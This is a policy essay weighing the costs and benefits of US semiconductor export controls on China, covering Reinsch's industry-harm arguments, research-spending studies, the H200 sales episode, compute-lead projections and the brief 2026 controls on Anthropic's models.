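Morrison Foerster says BIS has expanded its chip controls progressively over the whole period, "albeit in fits and starts". Reinsch was right that the controls would grow, but most of the growth so far has come from officials writing new rules. The mechanism he emphasised has had a smaller visible role, though it's hard to say how much smaller without an updated version of his 1 percent figure.

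### Closing loopholes or enlarging the yard

Defenders of the expansions say that many of them only made the original controls work. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted the November 2026 rule to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order.) The consultancy The Asia Group, in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), similarly interpreted the December 2024 rules as an attempt to close loopholes. Reinsch himself has called export controls an "eternal cat and mouse game", so he presumably expected BIS to keep updating them.

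This defence is strong where a company already under a control was getting the same capability another way. A Chinese AI developer that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia can train much the same model as one that owns them, so the remote-access rule mostly protects a restriction that BIS had already imposed. The 2023 headquarters test does the same for subsidiaries. The defence is weaker for high-bandwidth memory and the 24 types of equipment, because controlling them serves the original purpose but also adds new products to the yard. It is weakest for the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have brought companies in friendly countries into a worldwide licensing system to reduce leaks to a few hostile countries.

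Closing loopholes can also continue for a long time, because each new threshold gives chip designers a new limit to design under. Triolo points out that Nvidia redesigned its chips after the 2022 rule and again after the 2023 one. In April 2025, he notes, the government told the company that the second redesign needed an export licence too, with a presumption of denial. President Trump soon reversed that decision. If every chip that is nearly as good as a banned one counts as a loophole, the limit will keep moving down.

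Critics trace the growth in controls to the aim of a lead "as large as possible", which gives officials no reason to stop. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS made a version of this argument in his 2024 New York Times essay *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence*. He thought the slogan "made sense at first" as a compromise between competing pressures, but argued that the Biden administration was achieving neither of its two conflicting goals, a fundamental shift in technology competition and a stable world economy. His criticism of the strategy's contradictions doesn't imply that he opposes controls in general. He also predicted that Trump would probably use Biden's tools "at full force". Trump's record has been much more mixed. His administration abandoned the diffusion rule and opened the H200 to licensing before the tightening of November 2026.

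A recent estimate shows why the missing limit matters. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that enforcing the remote-access rule, stopping chip smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences would raise the US advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Under Sullivan's formula, 12 is better than 6, but 20 would be better still. Some supporters of tight controls argue more specifically that AI may soon help to build its own successors and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage. This explains the urgency, but not how large an advantage would be enough.

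Triolo wants to bring back a sliding scale. He would redefine "advanced" manufacturing as 3 or 2 nanometres, set the line for AI chips at Nvidia's newest or upcoming designs, review the thresholds regularly and lift the controls on memory altogether. He is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, and gives much weight to the losses of US companies. His proposal would add the stopping point that Sullivan's formula lacks, but officials would still have to decide how many generations behind is far enough. Triolo supports selling the H200 partly because it is more than 18 months behind the best chips. Opponents of those sales reply that a chip of that age could still help Chinese developers train and run their models.

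## What broad controls cost US industry

Reinsch thinks controls that hurt American companies also hurt the American military. In *Walk the Line*, he credited the idea to William Perry, President Clinton's defense secretary. Perry saw that modern weapons depended on chips and software that commercial companies had developed, and that the military bought only a small part of what those companies sold. The government therefore had to let the companies export to keep them healthy. Reinsch argues that companies spend much of their revenue from sales to China on research, which keeps them ahead of foreign rivals and gives US forces better equipment.

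The link between revenue and research is the easiest part of Reinsch's argument to doubt. As he says, a company that makes no money can't pay for research, but the big American chip companies make plenty. His argument depends on the narrower claim that losing some Chinese sales makes these companies do less research than they otherwise would.

In late 2022, Reinsch put "a fair estimate" of the lost sales at $4–6 billion, mostly in chipmaking equipment, without saying over what period. He also asked how the October rule would affect US companies' revenue and research, whether it would speed up China's own development, whether other countries would remove American technology from their products to avoid future controls, and whether those countries would try to compete in the industry themselves.

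### Lost sales

US companies had a lot to lose. In 2022 China bought 31.4 percent of the world's chips, and US firms had 53.4 percent of the Chinese market, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. US firms' sales to China therefore made up about a sixth of the world market. The October rule covered only a small part of that trade. Two years later, in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, Reinsch judged that the effect on revenue had been small for chipmakers and larger for toolmakers.

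Even the toolmakers' losses are hard to find in their accounts. Gregory Allen, then a colleague of Reinsch's, collected the figures for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. At the three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (2024 is an estimate). Allen thinks this was most likely because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. If so, some of those sales replaced later ones.

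Toolmakers told Reinsch and his co-authors that their Chinese sales would have grown much faster if customers hadn't been replacing American machines. That may be true, but the companies have an interest in saying it, and two toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report.

Some of the cost may also have fallen on American factories rather than on the companies themselves. US toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times US equipment exports there in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies were shipping more from plants abroad. Industry sources told Allen that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

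The best evidence of harm comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that compared US suppliers whose Chinese customers had been added to BIS lists with similar unaffected suppliers. The affected suppliers' shares had an abnormal decline of 2.5 percent, or $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell. They dropped Chinese customers not on any list, and over the next three years they did not replace the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

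*Collateral Damage* mistakenly attributes the $130 billion to the October 2022 rule. The study that produced the figure covers Chinese organisations added to several BIS lists over many years. The figure also measures a fall in market value, so it can't be compared directly with Reinsch's estimate of lost sales.

### Research spending and the AI boom

If Reinsch is right about research, companies hit by the 2022 controls should have spent less on it than they would have otherwise. Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow in Reinsch's programme, looked for this effect in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*. He took the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor stock index and used their earnings calls to decide which ones the controls had affected. Comparing the two years before and after the controls, he found that research spending rose by 68 percent at affected companies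 and 27 percent at the others.

This doesn't mean the controls helped, because the rule targeted AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the companies it affected were the ones best placed to profit from the AI boom. Nvidia's research budget could grow very quickly and still be smaller than it would have been with unrestricted access to China. Schumacher's figures are consistent with a modest loss of research, though not with a collapse.

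His other comparison mostly avoids this problem. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, before the AI boom, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. The listing appears to have had no effect on research spending, though losing most sales to one customer is a milder shock than losing part of a national market. Two other studies also did not find the damage Reinsch expects. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, an undergraduate thesis (Compton, 2026), found no significant effect of the 2022 controls on research spending. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, even at companies that were cutting jobs.

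Whether a lost sale hurts research probably depends on whether the buyer can buy elsewhere. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company models world demand for chips and doesn't much care which country makes them. That makes sense for a company with no real rival in its most advanced machines, because a factory in Taiwan or Arizona will need the machine that a Chinese factory can't buy. A company with strong foreign competitors can lose the customer to them permanently.

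### Replacing American parts

Reinsch cites commercial satellites as a precedent for permanent losses. From 1999, US law subjected satellites to the stricter export rules for weapons, and a European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without the controlled American parts. Reinsch calls the cost to the US industry "well-documented" but doesn't give a figure. The case shows that foreign manufacturers will redesign a complex product to avoid US rules, but it doesn't show how many would do so in chipmaking, where the parts are different and often harder to replace.

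There is some evidence that it is happening there too. One person in the industry told Reinsch and his co-authors that a Japanese toolmaker was removing US components and advertising its machines as outside US jurisdiction. Allen's sources say Chinese customers have also begun to require foreign suppliers to remove US citizens from their supply chains. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-US suppliers of the listed Chinese firms earned more after the listings. Most of this is existing suppliers taking business from American ones. In 2022, Reinsch doubted that new countries would enter the industry soon, because entry takes so much money and expertise, and so far he appears to be right.

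Estimates of how far Chinese toolmakers have replaced foreign ones vary widely. Reinsch's report says that the share of chipmaking tools produced domestically rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023, which would be an unusually large rise for one year. Allen calculated that Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, by value, and cites an industry estimate of 15 percent. The gap is so large that the two reports are presumably measuring different things. Allen's figure is the better guide to lost revenue because it measures spending. A factory could buy many cheap Chinese machines and still spend most of its budget on a few expensive foreign ones.

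The problem also varies by technology. Reinsch and his colleagues think ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, are a good target for controls because China can't get them elsewhere. They are more worried about controls on machines for etching, depositing thin films and testing, which have several suppliers. In chip-design software, they found that shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement threatened US economic security more than replacement did. These findings support selective controls, but not the general claim that controls drive customers away.

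China can also work around a control without finding a substitute for the controlled product. Advanced packaging, for example, connects several weaker chips closely enough that they work like a stronger one. Reinsch reported that Huawei began exploring stacked chips in 2022 and that a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip already used a similar technique.

### China's purchases of the H200

If controls reduce US companies' sales to China, lifting them should restore those sales. The H200, an AI chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, provided a test. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and BIS changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026, as IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes.

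Sales did not recover quickly. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers. Beijing was now deciding which chips could enter the country. In August it approved the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company was understood to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside mainland China. Late that month, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

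Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that it was no longer shipping them. In one quarter, a single company had sold about half of Reinsch's 2022 estimate for the whole industry, using an old product. His estimate was reasonable for the market he was looking at, but AI has since made access to Chinese chip buyers worth far more.

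One reading of this episode is that the controls drove China away from American technology. Beijing had long wanted self-sufficiency, but Chinese chipmakers often ignored that goal and bought American equipment because it was better. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. The following year YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time on removing American technology. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it expected them and was preparing.

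The other reading is that China had already decided to become self-sufficient in chips. Its 2006 science plan called for this, and a 2015 roadmap set market-share targets for Chinese toolmakers. China also came to dominate solar panels without being provoked by US controls. Reinsch mostly accepts this reading. He wrote in 2022 that the new rule "reinforces that decision but did not cause it", and in 2024 that the controls had "no doubt accelerated" China's efforts.

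His position seems about right. The government's goal came before the controls, but the controls gave companies their own reason to pursue it. This weakens his cost argument, though. If China was going to replace American suppliers anyway, the controls cost those suppliers only the sales they could have made before then. The H200 sales suggest that those could still be worth billions of dollars.

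Allen takes the objection further with a thought experiment. Selling China nuclear submarines would bring the United States revenue and reduce China's need to build its own, but nobody thinks it would make America safer. China would copy the submarines and keep supporting its own shipyards. The example works well against the view that sales always help the seller stay ahead. It works less well against Reinsch, because he also wants to withhold the most dangerous items and because chips, unlike nuclear submarines, have large civilian markets.

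### The case for keeping China short of chips

Supporters of tight controls think the costs are worth paying because computing power may decide who leads in AI, and China can't yet make enough of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, much more than most people expected. Even then, the total computing power of its chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

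Huawei's individual chips also lag behind Nvidia's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The think tank IFP notes that Huawei does not plan to match even the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. On this view, selling the H200 gives China a chip it can't make for itself, and the revenue doesn't make up for that.

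Some of the evidence for substitution may be weaker than it seems. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But companies can gain that much of a market simply because their main competitor isn't allowed to sell there. Chinese AI developers may be buying more Chinese chips and still have much less computing power than they want.

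In Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections, strict enforcement doubles the US lead in computing power in 2027, but the results for later years are more complicated. In the "transactional" scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. This table shows the projected US advantage in 2030.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows weakly | Chinese chip production grows strongly |
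|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger lead whether Chinese production is weak or strong, which is a strong argument for it. But strict enforcement with strong Chinese production produces the same lead as the transactional policy with weak production. If strict controls caused China's production to grow strongly instead of weakly, as Reinsch fears, the United States would give up the revenue without gaining a larger lead in 2030, though it would still have had a larger lead in 2027. People who expect AI to start building its own successors soon will care most about the early years, while Reinsch's argument depends more on what happens later.

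I expect controls to have some effect on Chinese production, but Allen's evidence makes it hard to believe they explain the whole difference between the columns.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that anyone outside the United States, and foreign nationals inside it, were barred from both models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release.

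Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concern, and called the matter a "misunderstanding" (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Because the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, the company switched off both models for every customer. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

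Measured by the number of products, this yard was about as small as possible, but the control was extremely broad because it applied to almost everyone in the world and, in practice, to Americans too. The number of controlled items is therefore a poor measure of what a control costs.

Reinsch saw the case as an example of controls encouraging buyers to look elsewhere. Some businesses were nervous. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, warned that the government could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. Switching to another American company would not remove that risk. But nervousness doesn't show that US companies lost business, and an 18-day interruption is a weak test of whether customers would leave over a long one.

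Reinsch expected Anthropic to add safeguards and testing until the government was satisfied, but he was less confident that this would solve anything, since "there is never a permanent, foolproof fix". *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the controls ended after Anthropic worked with the government and the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns.

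Reinsch criticized both sides of the wider debate. In his view, hawks assume American technology will always be better and discount the harm that controls do to US industry, while their opponents ignore the risk of leaks. He found "no clear better choice", but in his analogy of a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster or by tripping the other runner, he preferred running faster.

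The advice to run faster is sensible for research, but it doesn't settle how broad controls should be. The United States can run faster and restrict sales at the same time. After 2022, the government restricted sales to China while the affected companies raised their research spending. The advice would help an official decide whether to approve an H200 application only if the official knew how much the lost sale would reduce research and how much the chip would help China. The studies of the 2022 controls don't provide either number.
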